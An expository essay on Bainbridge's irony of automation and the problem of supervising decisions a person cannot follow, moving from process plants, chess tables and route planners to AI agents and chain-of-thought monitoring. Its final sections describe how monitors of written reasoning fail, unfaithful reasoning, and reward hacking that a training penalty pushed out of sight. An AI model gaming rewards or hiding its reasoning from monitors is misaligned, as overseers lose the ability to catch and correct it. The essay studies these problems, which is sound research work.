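# Followable Automated Decisions, Human Oversight and the Irony of Automation

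## The irony of automation and the supervisor's job

The irony of automation is the finding that automating a task can add to the problems of the people who run it, because they keep the hardest part of the work and lose the practice it needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is its classic statement. The problem arises wherever an organisation installs an automated system and makes a supervisor responsible for watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. Bainbridge doubted that people could do this job as designers usually set it up.

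Bainbridge worked at University College London and first presented the paper at a conference on man-machine systems in Baden-Baden in September 1982. It is five pages long, including references. Most of it concerns process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. These plants were only partly automated. A computer might handle normal running and shut-down while people did the start-ups and dealt with anything unusual.

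Operators had a poor reputation at the time. Investigators blamed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly on operator error. After the accident, managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) describes Bainbridge's paper as one of several that explained why removing operators would make things worse.

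Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". The first examples concern designers who think operators are unreliable and want them out of the system. The designers' own mistakes are a major source of trouble in running plants. Bainbridge had little data on this because the people who collected it were reluctant to publish. These designers also still leave the operator every task that nobody could work out how to automate, often without anyone having thought about what a person would need in order to do those tasks.

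### Taking over

Automation leaves the operator with two tasks. The operator monitors the automatic system to check that it is working properly and, if it isn't, either calls someone more experienced or takes over the controls.

Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with as few actions as possible, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. Smooth control depends on fine judgements of how much to adjust and when, and those are the parts of a physical skill that fade fastest without use. An expert who has spent a long time watching a controller may therefore be a beginner again when it fails. A beginner who sees the temperature swinging also has trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was a bad one. By the time a takeover is needed, something has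 probably gone wrong with the plant itself, so the operator will need to take unusual actions, which requires more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Somebody also has to work out what the fault is, which takes knowledge of how the plant behaves. Bainbridge thought people build this knowledge by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice doesn't stick, and people are slow to recall what they rarely use, as anyone knows who has tried to remember a school subject years after the exam. The automated plants of 1983 had an advantage that hid the problem: their supervisors were former manual operators, living off skills from the old job. The next generation would have no old job to draw on. (Whether today's supervisors are losing their skills is a question with evidence of its own.)

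Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge's earlier research had found that operators keep predictions and decisions in their heads rather than raw readings. They think about what is about to happen and what they plan to do about it, and these thoughts take time to form. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over from a failing controller doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

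Strauch describes a cruise ship accident that shows how dangerous taking over from automation can be. The captain and staff captain of the Crown Princess entered the wrong sea state into the ship's automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they widened its steering limit to silence an alarm, then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. Within minutes the turns grew alarming. The mate switched off the automation and steered by hand, as crews learn to do, but this made the ship swing harder and harder until it heeled to 24 degrees. The accident injured 298 people. Strauch reads it as an almost exact case of what Bainbridge predicted in 1983, when she warned that an operator who takes over may set the process into oscillation. The accident is better evidence that operators need to know the current state of the process than that their skills fade, because nothing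 in Strauch's account indicates that the mate had forgotten how to steer, whereas he didn't know what settings the ship was following and had only minutes to find out.

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot just shut down, however, and some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for a person to respond. Bainbridge argued that a plant with such failures should not be built if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For cases between these extremes, operators can maintain their skills by running the process manually for part of each shift or by practising on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover them either. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the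 intelligence. It also follows that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on human training.

### Watching a quiet display

Bainbridge argues that monitoring, which looks like the easy half of the supervisor's job, is hard to do well. Her argument rests on research into vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, and particularly on the strong claim that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens.

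The research began during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate why British aircrew watching radar screens for U-boats in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as a flight went on, despite long training and strong motivation. Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book about tank crews. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

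Given those numbers, "impossible" is too strong. People are worse at watching after half an hour, but they still notice things, and the decline levels off at about that point.

Laboratory experiments may still overestimate how well a supervisor would detect failures. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. Some of the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, while a good industrial controller might go months without failing. However, when people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once, which is closer to a real control room, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though it was far from perfect throughout.

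Klein and Feltmate (2025) review 75 years of this research in *The Vigilance Decrement*. They note that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Psychologists still disagree about what declines. In some experiments people seem to lose the ability to tell a signal from the background, though some of this apparent loss may just be moments when they weren't looking. In many others they become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they expect too many at first and then lower their expectations. If that explanation is right, supervisors of a reliable machine are in an awkward position, because they learn from its good record to expect nothing.

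Bainbridge's own answer was to hand monitoring to an automatic audible alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators won't keep checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Plants sometimes made operators keep a log to force them to look, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

A working alarm may not be enough either. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms went off almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton. Strauch recounts how the operators mistook them for a harmless break in the flow, called in senior colleagues who agreed, and twice restarted the pumps. They learned that they had been pumping oil into a river more than 17 hours later, through a phone call from the site.

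### Checking a machine that does the job better

Bainbridge thought a more serious problem would remain even if the supervisor stayed alert. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to judge whether the system is doing the job well.

One difficulty is knowing what good performance looks like. In a batch process the right temperature changes from minute to minute, so the person watching needs special training or a display that shows the target. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay on safety researcher Sidney Dekker's website, concludes that monitoring can't be unskilled work, since an unskilled monitor wouldn't know what to look for.

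If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more precisely. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. They can only judge whether the decision seems acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, it is hard to see why that same judgement would be good enough to accept or reject them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", but later offered a partial solution for cases where someone must check the details, which is to make the computer decide in a way the operator can follow.

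Good automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the plane went into a spiralling dive. The crew regained control only seconds before the plane would have hit the sea. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems that fail obviously, but this autopilot did nearly the opposite, masking the fault until it could no longer correct for it.

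Bainbridge described the supervisor's job as very boring but very responsible, with no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

### How the paper has fared

Few papers in the field have been as influential. Strauch counted about 1,800 works citing it by November 2016, against 564 for a well-known earlier paper on flight-deck automation by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. Strauch concludes that the ironies remain unresolved and probably will for as long as no system is free of faults. Five years earlier, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) had reached much the same view in *The Ironies of Automation… Still Going Strong at 30?*. They looked at three fields where technology plays a critical role and found that the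 machines had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

Both retrospectives argue from cases, and Baxter and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to say how common the problems are. Accident reports are an especially skewed sample because they leave out flights on which the autopilot did better than a tired pilot would have. Strauch also reports that the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, and that as of 2017 its last fatal commercial jet accident had been in 2013. Flying became safer as automation spread, but better equipment, procedures and training contributed to this, so the figures can't establish whether automation helped on balance. The improvement is compatible with Bainbridge's claim that difficulties remain when a machine takes over the routine work, and that some of them pass to the person who is left.

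### The same job with a coding agent

Many software developers now supervise automation, as control-room operators do. They hand work to a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, and then supervise it. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers do this on their own projects. The researchers started from a framework that the engineer Thomas Sheridan had based largely on systems like autopilots and industrial robots, and revised it to fit what they saw. Their version has seven stages, including one still called Monitor and another, Manual Fix, that is close to what Bainbridge meant by taking over.

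The agent works in steps, which are intermediate judgements or actions that someone could assess separately, and it shows a record of them, called its trace. It occasionally stops to ask for permission to run a command, and the developer then becomes a reviewer, a supervisor checking one particular decision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This doesn't prove they were careless, since some actions are harmless and the survey didn't count mistakes. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished code. Most of the developers had less work to do with an agent, but many found supervising it mentally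 demanding.

Unlike Bainbridge's operator, a developer can usually take time to think, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. But the central irony still applies. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), the AI company Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about working with its model Claude. Some use it mainly for jobs they could do themselves, so that they can check the result. Others use it for work outside their expertise. One backend engineer had Claude build a complex user interface and said it did a far better job than the engineer could have, but someone still has to decide whether the interface is good.

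## The argument that supervised decisions must be followable

Bainbridge set out the "impossible task" and its partial solution in two short passages a page apart. Each leaves some premises unstated, so it helps to write them out.

### The impossible task

The earlier passage concerns a supervisor who watches a computer as it works. With two missing premises filled in, the argument runs:

1. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria.
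2. To check in real time that the computer is following its rules, a person would have to work through the same decision at the same pace (unstated).
3. So nobody can check this in real time, and the supervisor can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.
4. The company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for these decisions.
5. Judging whether a decision is acceptable takes the same judgement as making it (unstated).
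6. So the supervisor cannot tell which decisions to accept.

Bainbridge's argument is conditional on human judgement not being good enough. But some companies buy a computer because it is cheap or never gets tired. Their supervisors can still make acceptability checks, which means judging a decision or its result without following how the computer made it.

The claim about speed is true but may not matter. A computer that takes a millisecond to make a decision might make only one every ten minutes, leaving the supervisor ten minutes to check it. Whether the supervisor can keep up depends on how often decisions arrive and how long a proper check takes, and researchers can measure both. The claim also covers only decisions that engineers can fully specify. Nobody wrote out the rules by which a language model decides, so its supervisor has no written rules to check its decisions against.

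The idea that checking means redoing the work is weaker. In 1993 a researcher sent the computer scientists Mehlhorn and Näher a drawing of a network in which no lines crossed. Their software library included a test for whether a network can be drawn this way, and it had said that this one couldn't be. The drawing proved the program wrong, though Mehlhorn and Näher needed some days to find the bug. They concluded that a program should prove its answers in a way the user can easily check. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues tell this story in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) and report that they know of more than a hundred algorithms that do this. Each gives a certificate along with its answer, and the user needs to understand why the certificate proves the answer but not how the program found either.

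A certificate shows that the answer is right but doesn't show that the computer followed its rules, so it does not refute Bainbridge's third step as worded. Most supervisors would still be happy with the certificate. But certificates need an exact definition of a right answer, and for many problems nobody has found a suitable one. To judge how strong this objection is, someone would have to examine the decisions that supervisors face, count how many take less work to check than to make, and test whether people who have such checks catch the wrong decisions.

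The remaining premise is that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. But people often recognise a good solution they couldn't have produced, and they may have information the computer lacks. An experiment could test the premise by letting people who do worse than the machine at some task veto its decisions, then checking whether the pair does better than the machine alone. Bainbridge's conclusion is most convincing for a supervisor who has no extra information and no quick way to test the answer, but "impossible" is too strong for other supervisors.

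### If someone must monitor the details

The later passage starts from a disagreement between the supervisor and the computer:

1. A supervisor who doubts a decision needs to find out how far they agree with it, by going back through its steps to the point where they part ways with the computer.
2. They can do this only if the computer used methods and criteria they can follow, at a rate they can follow.
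3. So if a person must monitor the details of the computer's decisions, the computer has to decide in that way, even when another method would be more efficient.

Bainbridge argues that automated decisions must be followable if someone is to monitor them in detail, not that all of them must be followable or that someone must always monitor them. An organisation can therefore either limit the machine to methods its supervisors can follow, or let it use whatever works best and give up detailed monitoring. If the machine is unrestricted, a supervisor can't check its steps, even if that is officially their job. There are several alternatives to detailed monitoring, but they have their own problems.

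That combination is still common. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, complain that industry guidelines and product notices tell users of AI agents to audit and double-check them, while the agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can meaningfully review. Others accept the choice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concedes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. Limiting the machine is unattractive partly because it takes away what the customer paid for. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that establishing oversight of agents can be expensive and can undermine their main selling point, their ability to work on their own.

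Even a followable machine can hinder more than it helps. Bainbridge mentions a study, reported by A. R. Ephrath in 1980, in which a system performed worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

A year after Bainbridge's paper, Michie and Johnston (1984) reached a similar conclusion in *The Creative Computer*, but did not make it conditional. They wanted any computer with complex or responsible work to stay within what they called the human window, where it stores and processes information on a human scale. A program outside the window is incomprehensible because it gives either too little explanation or too much. A program that looks up its answers in an enormous table gives too little. One that searches through millions of possibilities gives too much, since it can print them all but nobody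 could digest the result.

Michie and Johnston also considered the objection of a "technomorph", who thinks a machine should solve a problem in whatever way suits a machine and sees no reason for programmers to copy the defects of the human brain. They answered that the lost performance is acceptable because machines keep getting cheaper and people don't. This is a good answer if the followable method merely needs more computing, but not if it makes worse decisions, because cheaper computing doesn't make up for a wrong diagnosis. Running the same task with and without the restriction would show whether decisions get worse, provided the comparison counts the mistakes that supervisors catch only in the followable version. Michie and Johnston exempted simpler jobs. If a program schedules work better than the project director and the director likes the schedules, they saw no harm in a black box.

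The other premises are also open to dispute. A supervisor who doubts a decision might not need its steps, because they could test the result, ask a colleague or refuse the decision. Going back through the steps, however, shows where the trouble is, so the supervisor can keep the sound part. Experimenters could test whether this helps in practice by planting errors in some decisions, then showing some reviewers the steps and others only the answer. They would also need to count the good decisions that each group rejects.

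The requirement about rate depends largely on what happens while the supervisor is thinking. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person who works as a gate, and must approve a decision before it goes ahead, from one who works as a switch, and can stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead. A reviewer working as a gate can take as long as they need over any one decision, although a queue may build up. A reviewer working as a switch has only until the decision takes effect to stop it, but if the effect is reversible, they can still read the record afterwards and undo the damage. The requirement is therefore strictest for decisions that take effect quickly and permanently, and an organisation could count how many of its decisions do so.

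### What there is to follow

"Followable" could describe the process itself, an account of the process, or a separate justification of the result. If the process is followable, the computer decides by methods a person understands. An account of the process must be faithful, meaning that it matches how the computer reached the decision. A separate justification lets a person check the answer however the computer found it.

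Bainbridge says that the computer must *make* its decisions using methods the operator can follow, so an explanation added afterwards wouldn't meet the requirement. Michie and Johnston insist on the same thing. They compare putting a friendly interface on an incomprehensible program to handing out telescopes in Dover to people who want to see the Eiffel Tower, when the curve of the earth blocks the view.

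One objection is that Bainbridge's requirement asks for more than her reason for it supports. The supervisor wants to go back through the decision, and a readable, faithful account would let them do so even if the underlying process were unlike human reasoning. But such an account may be hard to get. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes research showing that the reasoning a language model states can leave out the features that drove its answer. A supervisor who goes back through that reasoning may agree with every step and learn nothing about the decision. Researchers can test an account by changing something it leaves out and seeing whether the decision changes too. If accounts regularly fail such tests, Bainbridge's stricter requirement seems justified.

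### A chess move nobody can explain

In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories built a program that played the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook perfectly. According to *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018), the program listed all 1.9 million legal positions and marked those in which one side was checkmated. It then worked backwards, marking the positions from which a player could give mate in one move, then the positions in which every legal move led to one of those, and so on until it could mark no more. The queen's side wins from most positions, and the longest win takes 31 moves.

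At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Thompson invited two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to play the queen against the program. They couldn't win, although masters considered this ending a routine win and every position the two men faced was winning for them. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, but the program did so repeatedly. Berliner and Day wanted to know why, but according to Michie and Johnston, the only answer available was "It's in the table."

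Suppose the program plays the side with the queen and makes a move that looks pointless but forces mate in 25. The process is simple in that anybody who knows the rules can check a single entry in the table, but there are far too many entries for a person to check them all. A faithful account of the move is easy to give, because the move came from the table, but that account helps nobody. The justification is more useful, because a second program could check every mark in the table against the marks on the positions one move away, and if they all agreed, the move would certainly win. The master would then have excellent grounds for trusting the move without understanding its purpose.

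This counts against Bainbridge's argument if the master only has to approve the move, but supports it if the master has to finish the game. Berliner and Day knew that the queen should win but not how to win with it. Friedel tells a more encouraging story about 14-year-old Peter Leko, who also failed against the computer, but worked out a winning strategy in his head in bed that night and won flawlessly the next morning. Leko didn't need to follow the table because he had found his own method. It is doubtful how widely this would work, because programmers have since built tables for endings with up to seven pieces, and Friedel calls their play completely incomprehensible.

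Michie and Johnston were more worried about air traffic control and air defence. They imagined two supervisors whose system does the equivalent of separating its king and rook, and who cannot tell whether it has malfunctioned or made a brilliant move. The supervisors are worse off than the chess master because nobody can list every state of an air traffic system and mark which ones lead to safety.

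### The house across the street

The delivery company UPS plans its drivers' routes with a program called ORION. *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, in Transport Topics, describes a ride-along on which ORION sent the driver past several houses where parcels were due, on the way to a different delivery. Levis, who spoke for UPS in Predictive Analytics World, described a hypothetical driver whose route skips the house across the street. Stopping there now might save a mile later in the day, but the planned route saves three miles overall.

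The driver can't follow the planner's process, which compares far more routes than anyone could consider. For the simplest kind of route, from a depot to one destination, there is a neat justification that avoids the process altogether. Let *c(u, v)* be the driving time, always more than zero, along the road from junction *u* to junction *v*. The planner writes a number *D(v)* on every junction, which is supposed to be the shortest driving time from the depot. McConnell and colleagues show that all the numbers are right if three conditions hold:

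- *D* is 0 at the depot.
- For every road, *D(v) ≤ D(u) + c(u, v)*.
- Every junction *v* except the depot has some road leading into it for which *D(v) = D(u) + c(u, v)*.

The second condition means that the numbers never rise by more than the driving time, so no route reaches a junction faster than its number. The third means that one can trace a route back from any junction to the depot along roads where the driving time exactly matches the difference between the numbers, which fall at each step. This route takes exactly the time written at the junction. If the odd detour is such a route, no other route is faster. A short program can check all this, and Rizkallah formally verified a checker for shortest paths in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*.

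Real delivery rounds have many stops and side conditions, which make them much harder to certify. In *Paths, Proofs, and Perfection*, Sidorov, de Almeida Correia and colleagues (2024) devised proofs for routes with such conditions, partly because operators may distrust a planner's "peculiar edge choices". A typical step in one of their proofs is easy to follow. It rules out a junction because reaching it takes 11 units and getting from there to the destination takes another 3, when a route of 13 already exists. But they judged the proofs mainly by their building blocks and length, which are only a rough guide to whether a dispatcher would understand them. A proof can also be far too long for a person to read. Sidorov and colleagues mention one for a mathematical problem that takes up more than 200 terabytes.

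A valid proof can still support a bad route, because it relies on driving times that may be wrong. *UPS driving performance by optimizing driver behavior*, from D3 at Harvard, reports that drivers who leave ORION's route must explain why, and that their reasons include traffic delays and construction. A driver who knows that a road is closed can rightly reject a route they could never have planned. This is a clear exception to the premise that judging a decision takes the same ability as making it. To use that knowledge, the driver needs to see which facts and criteria the planner used, but not how it searched for the route.

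### What the supervisor wants it for

The two cases come out differently because following a decision serves several purposes, and Bainbridge's requirement suits some of them better than others.

A separate justification, where one exists, is the best way to catch errors because reviewers can use it to establish whether an answer is right without studying the method. Mitchell and colleagues argue that checking outputs alone isn't enough for AI agents, partly because an agent can delete files or make private data public along the way. Their argument supports checking an agent's actions as well as its final product, but it doesn't by itself show that reviewers must follow the reasoning behind each action. When no independent test exists, however, that reasoning may be all they can check.

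Bainbridge's strict reading makes most sense when the purpose of supervision is to take over from the machine. Whoever takes over must continue from where the machine stopped, and they can't work out what to do next just from a proof that everything was right up to then. They need to know what the machine was doing and how, and they need a workable method for finishing the job. That method can be their own, as Leko showed, if they have had time to find one.

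Responsibility requires a faithful account of the decision, especially after something has gone wrong, when there is no valid proof of the right answer to inspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a tracing condition, which requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who is formally responsible but can neither understand nor change the system doesn't meet this condition. An account produced after an accident can help investigators, but it can't show that the manager understood the system beforehand. Understanding alone is also not enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: knowledge, the power to change the outcome, self-control and the right intentions. Baum and Laux warn that a process can require a person to click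 "approve" on every decision without that person providing any real oversight.

People who contest a decision usually want to know why it went one way and not another. Someone whose loan application failed may ask why a neighbour with the same income got a loan. Proof that the decision satisfies the bank's formula doesn't help an applicant who thinks the formula is unfair. A plausible justification that played no part in the decision is worse, since the applicant could refute it and the real reason would still stand. Michie and Johnston wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable". To refute a decision, the applicant needs a faithful account of the facts and criteria the bank used, in terms they can argue with. They don't need to know the bank's method of calculation, and they can take a week to read the account.

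## What makes a decision's steps followable

A record of a decision is followable if a given reader, in the time available, can understand each step and spot an error in it. A page of chemical equations, for example, may be followable for a chemist with ten minutes, but not for that chemist with ten seconds or an accountant with a whole afternoon.

The part about spotting errors matters because people can feel that they have understood something when they haven't. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) similarly call an output legible if the reader understands it well enough to spot any possible error. They measured legibility by asking people with limited time to judge whether solutions to school maths problems were correct. This test is looser than the definition, since a reader can judge a solution correctly while misunderstanding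 half its steps.

### Followable, faithful, checkable, explained

A decision can have any one of these four properties without the other three. Suppose a shop's software orders 400 umbrellas for November and shows the manager its reasons: the shop sold 380 last November and sales are growing by 5 percent a year, so it will need about 400. The manager can follow every step and would notice if last year's figure were wrong. But suppose the software actually copied the number from a supplier's email. The record is then unfaithful and doesn't explain how the software reached its decision. The order isn't checkable either, because nobody can verify a forecast for November until November is over.

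A faithful record can be just as unhelpful. If the software runs on a neural network, an engineer could print out every multiplication the network performed. The printout would match the process exactly, but the manager couldn't follow it or use it to tell why the software chose 400 or whether 400 was right.

An answer is checkable if someone can verify it from what the system shows, regardless of how the system found it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check this by multiplying the two numbers, even though the program shows no steps and gives no reasons.

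An explained decision comes with an account of how the system reached it. An explanation such as "The software balanced seasonal demand against storage costs" is too vague to follow, may be false, and gives the manager no way to verify the order. Kirchner and colleagues note that an explanation describes the system's reasoning whether or not that reasoning is good.

### Completeness and soundness

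Kirchner and colleagues define checkability exactly. They borrow a set-up from theoretical computer science in which a prover produces solutions and a verifier judges them. Both are language models in their work, but the verifier could be a person.

Let *x* be a problem from a set *X*, and let *π(x)* be the solution that the prover *π* writes for it. Let *correct(x, π(x))* be 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The verifier's score, *v(x, π(x))*, runs from 0 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance. Finally, let *H* be the family of models that the prover belongs to, such as models of a certain size and design. The prover is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

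- Completeness: for every *x* in *X*, *correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1*. The prover always answers correctly, and the verifier always accepts its answers.
- Soundness: for every prover *π′* in *H* and every *x* in *X*, if *correct(x, π′(x)) = 0* then *v(x, π′(x)) = 0*. No prover in the family can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer, even by trying to deceive it.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, but it is useless because it also rejects correct answers. One that accepts everything is complete as long as the helpful prover is always right, but any dishonest prover could fool it.

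People and language models can't meet this standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should recognise most of its right answers and rarely accept wrong ones. This last requirement, soundness, is harder to establish because researchers can't try every possible deception and can only report how the verifier did against the attacks they tried.

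Kirchner and colleagues also connect the definition to a game. The verifier earns points for judging solutions accurately. The prover, assigned to be either helpful or sneaky, earns points for playing its role and for being convincing. The researchers proved that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds. The proof assumes that a prover could be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Real language models are more limited and partly random, so the theorem suggests a way to train them but doesn't guarantee the result.

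Neither formula refers to what happens inside the prover. Two provers that write the same solution get the same verdict, even if one worked out the answer and the other guessed it and then made up a derivation. Kirchner and colleagues intend this because they think that in high-stakes settings, whether an answer is right matters more than whether people understand how the model got it.

The definition counts a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, even if the visible steps are wrong, so a solution with two errors that cancel out should pass. This is fine for a reviewer who only needs to know whether to accept the answer, but much less useful to a supervisor who wants to find the step they dispute.

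### Five conditions for monitoring written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and AI companies use other models to monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that such monitoring depends on five conditions:

1. The written reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks. This fails if the model can do the work internally, in numbers that never become text.
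2. People can read it. This fails if the wording drifts into a compressed language that suits the model.
3. It is faithful. This fails if the model writes a justification for an answer it had already settled on, if the text merely accompanies a different internal computation, or if the real reasoning sits in a hidden code.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour. This fails if the monitor is too weak, if it colludes with the model, or if the model's excuses convince it.
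5. Reading the reasoning catches more than watching the model's actions alone. This fails if the reasoning is too poor to help, or if monitors get just as good at judging actions.

Davies and Bearman call these conditions a chain because if an early one fails, the later ones no longer matter. Written reasoning that people can't read doesn't help them, even if it is faithful.

The beginning of the chain became harder to follow in 2026. In September OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning and was substantially harder to monitor than earlier models. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, 2026). Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning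 internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. The written reasoning of such a model could be accurate and still leave out most of its reasoning. Some researchers therefore want developers to report a model's "opaque serial depth", the longest computation it can do without producing intermediate steps that people can interpret.

Readability is easier to judge, because strange wording is obvious. OpenAI published an example in which a model, told not to write code, considered whether anyone would find out if it did. "They can inspect vantage of conversation," it wrote. A reader can guess what this means, but a long trace like this would be hard to read. When OpenAI described a case of agents misbehaving in October 2026, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own reasoning, presumably because readers would have found the original hard to understand.

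Davies and Bearman recommend scoring readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model assigns the score after researchers calibrate its ratings against human ratings. Google reports such a score for its newest model, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) calls the model's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, also describes the model's reasoning as readable by default. Anthropic and OpenAI publish evidence about readability too, but the three companies define it differently, so their results don't show which deployed model is hardest to read or how quickly readability is drifting, if at all.

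A good score also wouldn't show that a decision's steps are followable. The rubric measures whether a person with the user's language skills could follow the reasoning without help. It has no time limit and doesn't test whether the person would notice a mistake, so ten thousand lines of plain English could get full marks.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

Researchers need several tests for faithfulness because a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. They check for justifications made up afterwards by putting a hint in the question, seeing whether it changes the model's answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test whether the model uses its written reasoning at all by altering or removing part of the text and seeing whether performance falls. They look for a hidden code by rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning.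 If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that a reader couldn't see.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the finding stated in its title. The problem persists in newer models. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its recent tests, though less in more powerful models, and that OpenAI's tests suggest Astra is less faithful than a previous model in some scenarios.

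In March 2026, models seemed mostly unable to shape their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules in 0.3 percent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR" but used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times.

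Six months later OpenAI reported that Astra had substantially more control over its reasoning than its recent predecessors. Google found that Argon had no more control than an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for the length of the reasoning. But Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other current model. Control doesn't make a model deceptive, and thezvi notes that Argon does worse on hard tasks when it evades monitoring. Still, a model that can't shape its reasoning has little chance of deliberately disguising it, and developers can no longer count on models being unable to do so.

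There is good evidence that reading an AI's reasoning helps catch misbehavior. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a fairly simple monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning was much better at catching cheating than one that had access only to its actions and outputs. However, Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports newer research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Reading the reasoning adds most when the actions look harmless, but in those cases the monitor has little else to check the reasoning against.

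### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. Developers reward models for good results, and models sometimes learn to score well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Models often discuss these shortcuts in their reasoning. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI paper's warning that models penalised for this discussion can keep misbehaving while hiding their intent.

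Cheng quotes figures from an example in Google's October 2026 report. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

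These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the features of the solutions are a fair measure of the amount of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). The penalty is the likely cause of this increase, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The reasoning still had some value at the end, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks showed up in it.

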